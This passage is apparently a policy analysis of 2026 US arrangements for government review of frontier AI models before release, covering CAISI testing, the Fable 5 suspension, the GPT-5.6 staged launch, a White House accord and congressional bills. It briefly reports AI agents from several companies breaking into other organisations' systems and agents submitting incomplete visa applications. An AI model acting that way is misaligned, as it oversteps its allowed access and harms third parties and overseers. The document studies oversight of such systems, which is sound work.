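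CAISI had fewer than 200 staff and no power to delay a release, and a company could leave its agreement at any time. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for telling the public about the tests. The announcement of the May agreements disappeared from the department's website within days.

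### Ninety, fourteen and thirty days

That same month, journalists obtained details of a draft executive order. The administration wanted access to frontier models 90 days before their public release, while some companies wanted to give it only 14 days, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*. A group of Republican politicians asked Trump to require government approval for "potentially dangerous" systems. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the order was delayed for weeks by infighting over how restrictive and mandatory the programme should be.

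The three numbers don't all count back from the same event, so the final figure, "up to 30 days", may not be as close to the companies' position as it looks. The draft's 90 days ended at public release. In the Federal Register text of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". A developer that gave the government access 30 days before its partners, and its partners access 60 days before the public launch, would therefore give the government the same 90 days as the draft.

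The order's 30 days come before release to trusted partners, which many reports miss. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, for example, describes the period as coming before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on March 1, 2027, and to the public on March 14. Under the order, agencies could have it from January 30, 43 days before the public. If the 30 days ended at public release, agencies could have it only from February 12, 17 days before the partners. If the partner stage were instead as long as the 63 days between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, a period ending at public release would begin 33 days after the partners got the model.

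The order also sets a maximum for the window but no minimum, so a developer that gave the government a model for two days would still meet the order's terms. A franchise buyer, by contrast, must have the seller's document for at least 14 days.

### What section 3 provides

Section 3 contains the rules on frontier models. It gave several agencies, led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and decide how well a model must do on them to become a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems, decides whether a model qualifies.

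The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Through it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to qualify
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners who will get the model early

Because the trigger is classified, a developer can't work out for itself whether its model is covered. Letting developers ask is a sensible solution, at least for those willing to talk to the NSA. But outsiders still can't tell whether a model that skipped the review should have gone through it.

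The trigger also concerns only hacking. The order would not cover a model that was mediocre at finding software flaws but very good at helping design a biological virus, although CAISI could still test it under its separate agreements.

Section 3 doesn't list any document for the developer to file. Agencies get the model, but not necessarily the test results, the description of the safeguards or the reasons for release that a European Model Report contains. The Congressional Research Service warns participating companies that officials may ask probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of attempts to break its safeguards. But section 3 doesn't oblige a developer to answer. If reviewers needed ten days to repeat hacking tests that the developer had already run, they would use up a third of the thirty-day maximum.

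Other parts of the order do more for the software maintainer. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse by July 2 to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and help distribute patches. The clearinghouse resembles the coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2024. CISA had to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. However, the order doesn't require the agencies testing a model to tell the clearinghouse what they find, and the Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal 2027 money to run it.

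The order disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement for new models. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer whose review lasted 40 days couldn't sue under it.

### The case for a voluntary route

Four weeks before Trump signed the order, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that he had no clear legal authority to make developers submit their models. The most promising law was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Biden had used for his own order. It lets a president put defence contracts ahead of other work, offer incentives to produce critical goods, and collect information from companies. Officials have generally used the power to collect information to inspect books and records for weak points in supply chains. Ball and Frazier thought making a company hand over an AI model didn't fit any of these purposes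 well. They also thought using two other laws, on economic emergencies and communications, would require such strained readings that courts would probably reject them.

They proposed that developers voluntarily let CAISI test models two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found that a model would expose local governments to attack, for example, it would tell CISA immediately. CISA's director could then use an existing federal fund to pay for vulnerability assessments, threat detection and other help. They thought developers would agree because no company wants to have skipped federal testing just before a wave of attacks. They imagined a laboratory releasing a model with strong hacking abilities days before the November elections, after which losing candidates could blame it for the results.

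This plan is better designed for defenders than section 3 because it specifies who would use the test results and how. CAISI would also rely on publicly disclosed evaluations, so companies and customers could see what it was measuring. But CISA can use the fund only if a "specific significant incident" is likely to occur imminently, and officials might struggle to show that a general improvement in hacking ability met that condition. Two or three weeks would also be too short for the maintainer who needs 35 days, even if CAISI finished its tests immediately.

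Ball and Frazier asked whether a president could require vetting before a model is released. In June, the administration found a way to remove a model that had already been released.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, three days after Fable 5's release, Anthropic received the directive barring foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company disabled both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, describes the directive as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

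The administration feared that hostile users could jailbreak the models, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The directive gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix any flaws. Programmers make the same request every day. This account comes from the company the order hurt, and outsiders had no published finding to compare it with.

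In late June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, according to DW, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fable 5 was therefore unavailable for 19 days. Bove rounds this to two weeks, and *Fable’s Return and Fallout* to three.

In return, according to Cyber Security News (2026), Anthropic had to agree to report security risks and to work with the government on how it would release future models, and the Commerce Department kept the right to bring the controls back if it did not. Anthropic also said it would give federal authorities access to its frontier models before release. The executive order describes this access as voluntary, but Anthropic offered it just after the government had taken the company's best product off the market.

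Earlier government access had not prevented the dispute. Anthropic said the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Perhaps somebody discovered the technique only after launch, or the officials who objected were not the ones who had tested the model. Either way, Anthropic could not treat a completed test as permission. Its customers were also at risk, since an insurer that had moved its claims work to Fable 5 on Wednesday would have had to find another model by Saturday.

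Anthropic wanted Congress to give the government such a power, with a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### The launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on June 26. Before then, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked the company to release the model first to a small group of partners. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" ability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

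OpenAI agreed, and about 20 companies got the model on June 26. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved their participation. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had "shared" their participation with the government. If officials could remove a company from the list, they were deciding which companies could search their own code first.

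The public launch followed on July 9, so the request delayed it by 13 days. OpenAI complained that this kind of process keeps the best tools from people defending computer systems, and said it shouldn't become the long-term default. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. If so, defenders would lose more from a delay than attackers would. But attackers outside the preview couldn't use the model during those 13 days either, so the loss to defenders was probably modest unless criminals already had something comparable.

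### The framework that nobody outside can read

The agencies' framework was due by August 1. Three days later, officials went through it at the White House with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and the administration had no plans to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together some of its contents from unnamed sources and other reports:

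- It covers closed models that are "state of the art" and pose a risk to national security, but leaves both terms without a clear definition.
- Developers should submit a version as close as possible to the one they intend to launch.
- The government holds the model in a high-security environment and logs access in detail, while the developer limits its own employees' access.
- Officials from several parts of the government carry out the review.

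METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that differed from the one Anthropic released. Testing a nearly finished model avoids that mismatch, but the review then comes at the end of the schedule, when the developer has set a launch date and has little time to fix a problem that would take months of retraining.

The reported limit on employees is more surprising. California asks for summaries of the risks from internal use but doesn't restrict that use. A limit during the federal review would restrict it, but for no more than 30 days, and a developer could have used the model internally for months before the review.

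Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. If the purpose is to prevent irreversible harm, they have a stronger case for inclusion than closed models, because published weights cannot be recalled. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which have little reason to volunteer for a review by the NSA. The framework would therefore achieve little against them, but that is no reason to leave out an American company planning to publish its weights. Some companies that publish weights fear that customers will prefer closed models because those look government-approved.

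### Reasons for secrecy and five questions

The White House gave no clear public reason for keeping the framework private. Forlini couldn't determine whether it did so to protect national security, to avoid comments from outside experts, or for some other reason.

The government has good reasons to classify the tests themselves. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model on them and make the scores meaningless. Tasks based on real, unpatched flaws would also be useful to criminals. Even a published pass mark might tempt a developer to tune its model to score just below it. Companies that hand over their most valuable models also need a promise of confidentiality, which the order gives them.

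None of this requires the government to hide how long a review can last or how it chooses partners. Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected that "secret, voluntary rules" couldn't regulate such an important technology. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that the government should review powerful models and keep some technical details classified. She points out that it has long done both under export rules. Officials published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds that brought a product under the rules, but kept their methods of assessing the products secret.

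She proposes judging the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can answer five questions:

| Question | What De Mooy wants | What the order provides, or officials have done |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Unclassified categories of capability and a stated standard of evidence | A classified test of hacking ability, with the decision left to the NSA director |
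| How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? | A fixed maximum, then release unless officials invoke a specific legal power | Up to 30 days of access before release to partners, and no rule for what follows |
| Who gets early access? | Published criteria | Joint selection with the developer; roughly 100 organisations had access by August, under unpublished criteria |
| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | Written reasons and an appeal to a different authority | No appeal |
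| What will the public learn, and when? | Yearly statistics, summaries for Congress and prompt notice of any restriction | No duty to report anything to the public |

De Mooy writes that, within days of the signing of Executive Order 14409, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Those reports had been one of the few ways for customers to compare a developer's claims with a government laboratory's findings.

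De Mooy also wants developers to be able to predict, before training finishes, whether a model will face review. That is difficult when the trigger is a measured ability rather than compute. She proposes a public screen, based on compute or capability, so that developers know when to expect a review, with classified tests later determining whether the model needs one. Her rule that a model may be released if the government does not respond suits the closed models that the framework reportedly covers, but it would be dangerous if officials later extended the framework to open weights.

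### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

After several companies' agents broke into other organisations' systems over the summer, the administration turned to developers' internal controls. On September 29, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The accord calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on models, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* quotes a promise to use "independent auditors" to check whether systems work as their designers intended. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it appears to have no legal force.

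The signatories differ from the companies that test with CAISI. Microsoft made a CAISI agreement in May but isn't among the six signatories, while Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but weren't among the five companies with agreements in May.

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. At its first meeting, on October 15, it adopted a charter giving it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that members discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting. Emil Michael, a defence official and one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

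Clayton has said the task force is considering making such reports mandatory, citing a test in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that he wants the government "informed" at each step without holding developers back. That describes a requirement for developers to disclose information, without a government power to approve what they do. The reports would mostly cover things that had already gone wrong.

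The accord set no deadlines until December 3, when the task force met with the six companies. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring whether its models reach into other systems in unexpected ways. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for its controls, and an independent committee of its board "will aim" to have met to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

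Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that there is no date for finishing an audit and no penalty for missing the deadlines. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, release a new model in mid-January and receive the first audit report in the summer. None of the deadlines is tied to a release, so they don't give anyone lead time before a model comes out. The companies also choose the auditors, which invites the "soft pressure" that Saurous described to California's senators.

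### Whether release now depends on approval

In law, it doesn't. The order disclaims preclearance, the CAISI agreements allow companies to leave, and the accord is a pledge.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration licenses frontier models anyway. The center is a left-leaning think tank that often criticizes Trump, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Their best evidence is the sequence of events in June. According to Politico, as cited by Bove, the administration asked Anthropic to pull Fable 5 voluntarily, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted. The government then used export controls. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted a request it openly disliked and released GPT-5.6 to the public the day after Axios reported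 that the administration had given it the "green light".

This is strong evidence about two models in one month but weaker evidence about the present, because both episodes came before the framework existed and officials may since have become more or less willing to intervene. Government intervention is also not the only cause of delays. OpenAI said it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of the model's own behaviour.

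The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It worries more about how an official could use unpublished criteria. For example, the government could accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee. Anthropic had particular reason to worry about fairness because the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

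Releasing a closed model with hacking abilities like those of Mythos seems to depend on the government not objecting, which is slightly different from needing its approval. The developer is in much the same position as merging companies in 2021, when the FTC warned some of them that they would complete their deals at their own risk. But the FTC would have needed a judge to stop them, whereas the Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market with a letter. A developer with hundreds of millions of users therefore has good reason to wait for the government's approval, even though no law requires it.

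## Bills in Congress on what must be filed before release

A federal statute could replace these informal arrangements with clear rules, but the proposals before Congress in December 2026 do little about lead time. The most detailed, the FRONTIER Act, would let a developer publish its report when it releases the model. The other three have no confirmed lead time in days.

### The four proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan has since been reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report summarised by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit requirements for the use of AI to build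 new models. The changes Politico reported don't include an earlier deadline for the report on a new model.

The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, is still an outline. Anthropic has shared its draft privately with members of Congress. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's consent for release.

In the table, the FRONTIER Act column follows the July text, the SAFE AI Act column follows the sponsors' announcement, and the Anthropic column follows Baker Botts' summary. The MONITOR Act column relies on published descriptions rather than the bill's text.

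| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Release of a new or substantially modified model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Frontier models; no threshold announced | Release of an advanced model | New models from the largest developers |
| Required contents | Basic facts, risk assessments and their results, extent of outside testing | Safety frameworks, incident reports and "increased transparency" | Unconfirmed | Safety plans and reports on new models |
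| Recipient | The public; Commerce Department gets an unredacted copy | Not announced | Federal government | The public; Commerce Department for incidents |
| Days before release | None | None announced | Unconfirmed | None in the summary |
| Internal deployment | Confidential risk summaries, normally every three months | Not announced | Unconfirmed | Government could seek to halt a model's use as well as its release |
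| If the reviewer is late | No review has to finish before release | Not announced | No release without consent, so presumably the developer waits | No deadline in the summary |
| Who can stop a release | Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | Government, under "targeted emergency authority" | Government, by refusing consent | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors are still seeking expert advice on the text. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy said developers should show they have done their homework before their systems "go into wide use". If the final text sets the deadline at wide use, a developer could give a model to selected partners before reporting on it.

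Bills that haven't passed by January will lapse, and Democrats will take control of both houses that month. They will have 56 senators, fewer than the 60 needed to end a filibuster. President Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, and could veto any bill they pass.

### What the FRONTIER Act adds to California's report

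The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows much of its wording from California's SB 53, including the rule that a developer must publish its report "before, or concurrently with" deployment. It fills several of the gaps in the California law:

- A developer that redacts its report must send the full text to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.
- The report must be machine-readable, so researchers could compare developers without searching long documents by hand.
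- A change in how a developer deploys a model, such as publishing its weights, can require a new report even if the model itself stays the same.
- Each day of a continuing violation counts separately, at up to $1 million a day. A report 42 days late, like xAI's card for Grok 4, could cost up to $42 million.

The bill is weaker than SB 53 on false statements because it forbids developers to knowingly make them in the report, but not in blog posts or interviews. Smaller developers would also disclose little about safety. Every frontier developer must report the risk assessments it carried out under its safety framework, but only large developers must have a framework, so a smaller one may have no assessments to report.

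The FRONTIER Act's new exception for confidential releases would give lead time to the government instead of the public. Suppose a developer gives a model to ten security companies on April 1, under confidentiality terms needed for security reasons, and releases it to the public on April 29. Under SB 53, the developer must publish its report on April 1. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could send the report to the Under Secretary on April 1 and publish it on April 29. Officials would have the report for 28 days before the software maintainer in the earlier example could see it.

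Large developers would also have to file a disclosure statement every year, and could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without one. The statement would cover only the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, with no information about its models.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill uses the same threshold for a catastrophe as SB 53. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing and then go to court.

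No other federal official could restrict a model on the same grounds. An administration that wanted to repeat June's export-control directive against Anthropic would have to give a different reason.

Anthropic's draft has a similar threshold for harm, but the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before it could halt a model, so customers could keep using the model during the case. Under the FRONTIER Act, the halt could come first, keeping the model off the market during the case. A wrong order would therefore do more damage to the developer under the FRONTIER Act, while the public would face more harm under Anthropic's draft if the court were slow to rule.

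Both powers would work better with a lead time between filing and release. An official who first reads a model's test results on release day can't use them to prevent the release, and if the model's weights are published, an order issued after release comes too late.

### Private evaluators, government testers and the public

The FRONTIER Act would also give officials information from licensed private evaluators, which it calls independent verification organizations. A very large developer would have to hire one and give it access to its staff, systems and unredacted records. The evaluator would judge whether the developer controls its risks well enough that the expected benefits of its models outweigh them.

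The evaluator must report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for softer wording before officials see it. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the evaluator then has seven days to say whether the fixes are adequate. A redacted copy reaches the public within 30 days.

None of these dates depends on a release. If an evaluator reported on January 4, 2027, and the developer released a much stronger model on February 1, the next regular report might not arrive until July. The evaluator would have to send an extra report within seven days of concluding that new capabilities had invalidated its earlier judgement, and would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary about an imminent catastrophic risk. A good evaluator might therefore send a warning before February 1, but the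 developer wouldn't have to wait for the evaluator's conclusion before releasing the model.

The case for private evaluators is that nobody yet knows how to test frontier models thoroughly. The Washington Examiner op-ed *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that the science must develop quickly and that much of the best independent work comes from small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. A legal right of access and a requirement that developers hire evaluators would attract money and talent to the field.

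In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a review for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) asks why the government shouldn't do the assessments itself. Governments usually rely on private assessors when there are too many assessments for officials to handle, but there are only about five frontier developers. Federal testers could also use classified knowledge of weapons, and they wouldn't be paid by the companies they assessed. Khan expects the main constraints to be scarce experts and secure computing facilities, so funding alone wouldn't be enough to build such a team.

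The FRONTIER Act would require private evaluators to be independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if models it had verified turned out to be poorly controlled, unless the evaluator had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But the bill would also protect evaluators from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, so victims could not recover damages from an evaluator that was merely careless.

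Government testers seem better suited to hacking and weapons tests, where classified information matters most. Private evaluators are better placed to follow a developer's work all year, which a small federal team would struggle to do. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) supports a law placing independent monitors inside every AI company. Monitors who watched the tests could do much of the reading and checking before the developer filed anything, which could shorten the waiting period.

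Under either arrangement, customers and outside researchers still need a public report. Khan warns that a laboratory that writes its own report and decides what to redact can withhold almost anything. She recommends fixed fields, a set place to file, a confidential full version for the regulator and someone to settle disputes over redactions. The FRONTIER Act provides for a confidential full version and lets the Under Secretary set the format, but its procedure for challenging redactions covers only the evaluators' reports.

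### When the tester runs out of time

None of the four proposals is known to combine a government test before release with a fixed deadline for finishing it. OpenAI proposed this combination on June 2, 2026, in the framework that Khan reviewed. Once CAISI had enough expertise, developers would have to submit the most capable models to it for testing before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed the deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

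Khan calls this a mandate "whose failure mode is automatic permission". Such a mandate protects least when testers are busiest. Suppose developers had submitted the four mid-November releases to CAISI on the same day under a 30-day limit, and CAISI could test two at a time, taking 30 days for each. CAISI would finish two on time, and the developers could release the other two untested. A developer that expected a bad result would also have a reason to submit its model when CAISI was busy.

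OpenAI's rule does guard against indefinite delay. If the government's silence counted as refusal, an administration could keep a model off the market by not funding the testers, and the developer would have no decision to appeal. EPA's backlog of new chemicals awaiting review shows how long such a wait can last.

Khan suggests replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension, or funding CAISI well enough to meet its deadlines. In the example, one 30-day extension would let CAISI test all four releases, two of which would come out a month late. This is a reasonable compromise for models that stay on the developer's servers. But a release of weights can't be undone, so a developer who plans to publish them should wait for the test result however long it takes, with a right to ask a court to order a decision.

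How much testing CAISI can do before a deadline also depends on its funding. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the June draft on which the FRONTIER Act was based would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029. Congress often appropriates less than it authorises. A statute could make the tests mandatory only in years when CAISI receives its full budget, which would be more honest than setting a deadline that CAISI is expected to miss.

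### AI's part in building new models

A report filed at release comes too late to reveal how a developer used the model beforehand. Developers increasingly use their models to write code and run experiments for the next generation, so an undetected fault in one model could affect its successor. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Trahan's revision also moves toward this kind of disclosure.

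The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a milder bill from Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, would extend the voluntary tests. It would require federal testers to check directly whether a model can do AI research by itself. They could also ask the developer how much work its AI systems complete without human review and how it made that estimate. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* reports that participation would remain voluntary, so a developer with an alarming estimate could decline.

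The question about method matters because the same facts can produce very different figures. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 changes to its training code in a month. Its engineers review the 200 largest, which average 400 lines each, and leave the other 800, which average 25 lines, to an AI system. Humans have skipped 80 per cent of the changes but only 20 per cent of the lines, so a developer that wanted to look careful would report the share of lines.

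Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure self-improvement. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop one with the developers, but Khan worries that whoever designs the measure will in effect decide what counts as dangerous. Still, the lack of a perfect measure is a weak reason to disclose nothing. A statute could start with a few simple counts, such as changes and lines that no human reviewed, and require every developer to define them the same way. Regulators could then at least see whether the numbers were rising.

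Competitors could also learn from these figures, so the details should go only to officials. The FRONTIER Act already has a confidential channel for summaries of the risks from internal use. Developers would file these summaries every three months unless the Under Secretary agreed to another schedule, whereas SB 53 lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule itself.

In his renewed call on November 30 to pace frontier AI development, Dario Amodei proposed requiring developers to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, well before release. An assessment before training can only predict what the model will be able to do, but one before internal use could include test results weeks or months before release. Amodei would let regulators block a release over any risk they found unacceptable. His company's draft sets a much higher bar, requiring the Commerce Department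 to convince a judge of a near-term danger of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage.

### Whether states could require more

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would preempt state law by barring states from setting their own requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as targets. If Congress required a catastrophic-risk report only on the day of release, no state could require it ten days earlier.

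The June draft was broader. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, it would have blocked for three years state laws on how developers build models, including a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption made it harmful overall. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, also objected to preemption in the July bill, and to the bill's lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

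Supporters of preemption argue that complying with one national rule costs less than complying with fifty state rules. They are right when states require different report formats and definitions, which take up staff time without making anyone safer. The argument is weaker for deadlines, because a developer can meet every state's deadline by meeting the strictest one.

Khan worries mainly about the order in which the parts of a federal law take effect. If the president signed the July bill on March 1, 2027, large developers wouldn't need a federal safety framework until March 1, 2028. Very large developers wouldn't have to hire a licensed evaluator until at least a year after the first one with room for new clients got its licence. If the override of state law took effect at signing, California's framework requirement would end a year before the federal one began. Rules can also take longer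 than planned. Khan notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the definition of an incident that companies must report was still not settled.

A simple fix is to let each state duty lapse only when the matching federal duty takes effect. The SAFE AI Act avoids the problem by setting a minimum that states can exceed, and Trahan's revision would do something similar by overriding only less stringent state laws. Her version would still need a rule for comparing laws. For example, a state might require a short summary 14 days before release, while the federal law required a detailed report on the day of release. Neither is clearly stricter overall, so courts would have to compare the laws duty by duty or decide whether timing or detail mattered more.

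### Objections to a binding wait

The best argument for a compulsory lead time is that a developer can't easily adopt one on its own. A company that gives software defenders 30 days' notice before release may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Schiff describes this as a collective action problem, in which companies that put safety first risk falling behind. A rule that made every developer wait would remove that disadvantage.

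However, a delay means that customers get a better product later, as do defenders who would use it to find flaws. OpenAI also fears that testing every version would discourage frequent small releases, which let a company learn from its users. These drawbacks are smaller if the wait applies only to models with newly dangerous abilities and can run while trusted partners have access. If only a short list of changes restarted the wait, as in the mortgage rule, most updates would not face a new one.

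Early filing also gives spies and competitors more time to steal secrets, though a 30-day lead time mainly adds the weeks before launch, since the same government office would hold a report filed on release day. The FRONTIER Act restricts incident and internal-use reports to officials who need to know their contents. The early notice to software maintainers needn't contain any secrets.

The burden on smaller companies is a better reason for lighter duties. Khan says audits and tests could be a tollbooth for a start-up about to reach the frontier. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by requiring frameworks and audits only from companies that, over three years, have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Its tier for very large companies, which involves licensed evaluators, covers those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

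Because a company must exceed both limits, a research laboratory that spent $3 billion and sold almost nothing would escape the framework and audit requirements, even though its model could be just as dangerous. Anthropic's June policy framework, on which its draft is based, closes this gap. According to Baker Botts, it would cover a developer of very large models with more than either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research.

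Competition with China is the most common political objection. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor of the June draft, warned that fifty different state laws could make America fall behind China. A single national waiting period would address her concern about the number of rules. A stronger objection is that if an American developer has to wait 30 days with every new model, a Chinese rival gets an extra month to win customers and learn from them.

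A wait before release doesn't stop research, because the developer can keep improving the model and using it internally. The FRONTIER Act also covers foreign developers that do business in the United States, so a Chinese company selling access there would face the same duties. Those duties would be much harder to enforce against a company that posted its weights on a foreign website.

A mandatory wait before release could do more harm than good if a comparable model came out elsewhere in the meantime. If a Chinese developer published a model with the same hacking ability on day 5 of an American rival's 30-day wait, attackers could use it from that day, while defenders might wait another 25 days for a better tool. A statute should therefore let the regulator end the wait early when a comparable model is already public, as the merger agencies can when they see no problem with a deal. The regulator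 should have to publish its reasons, so that developers couldn't use just any Chinese release as an excuse to cut the wait short.
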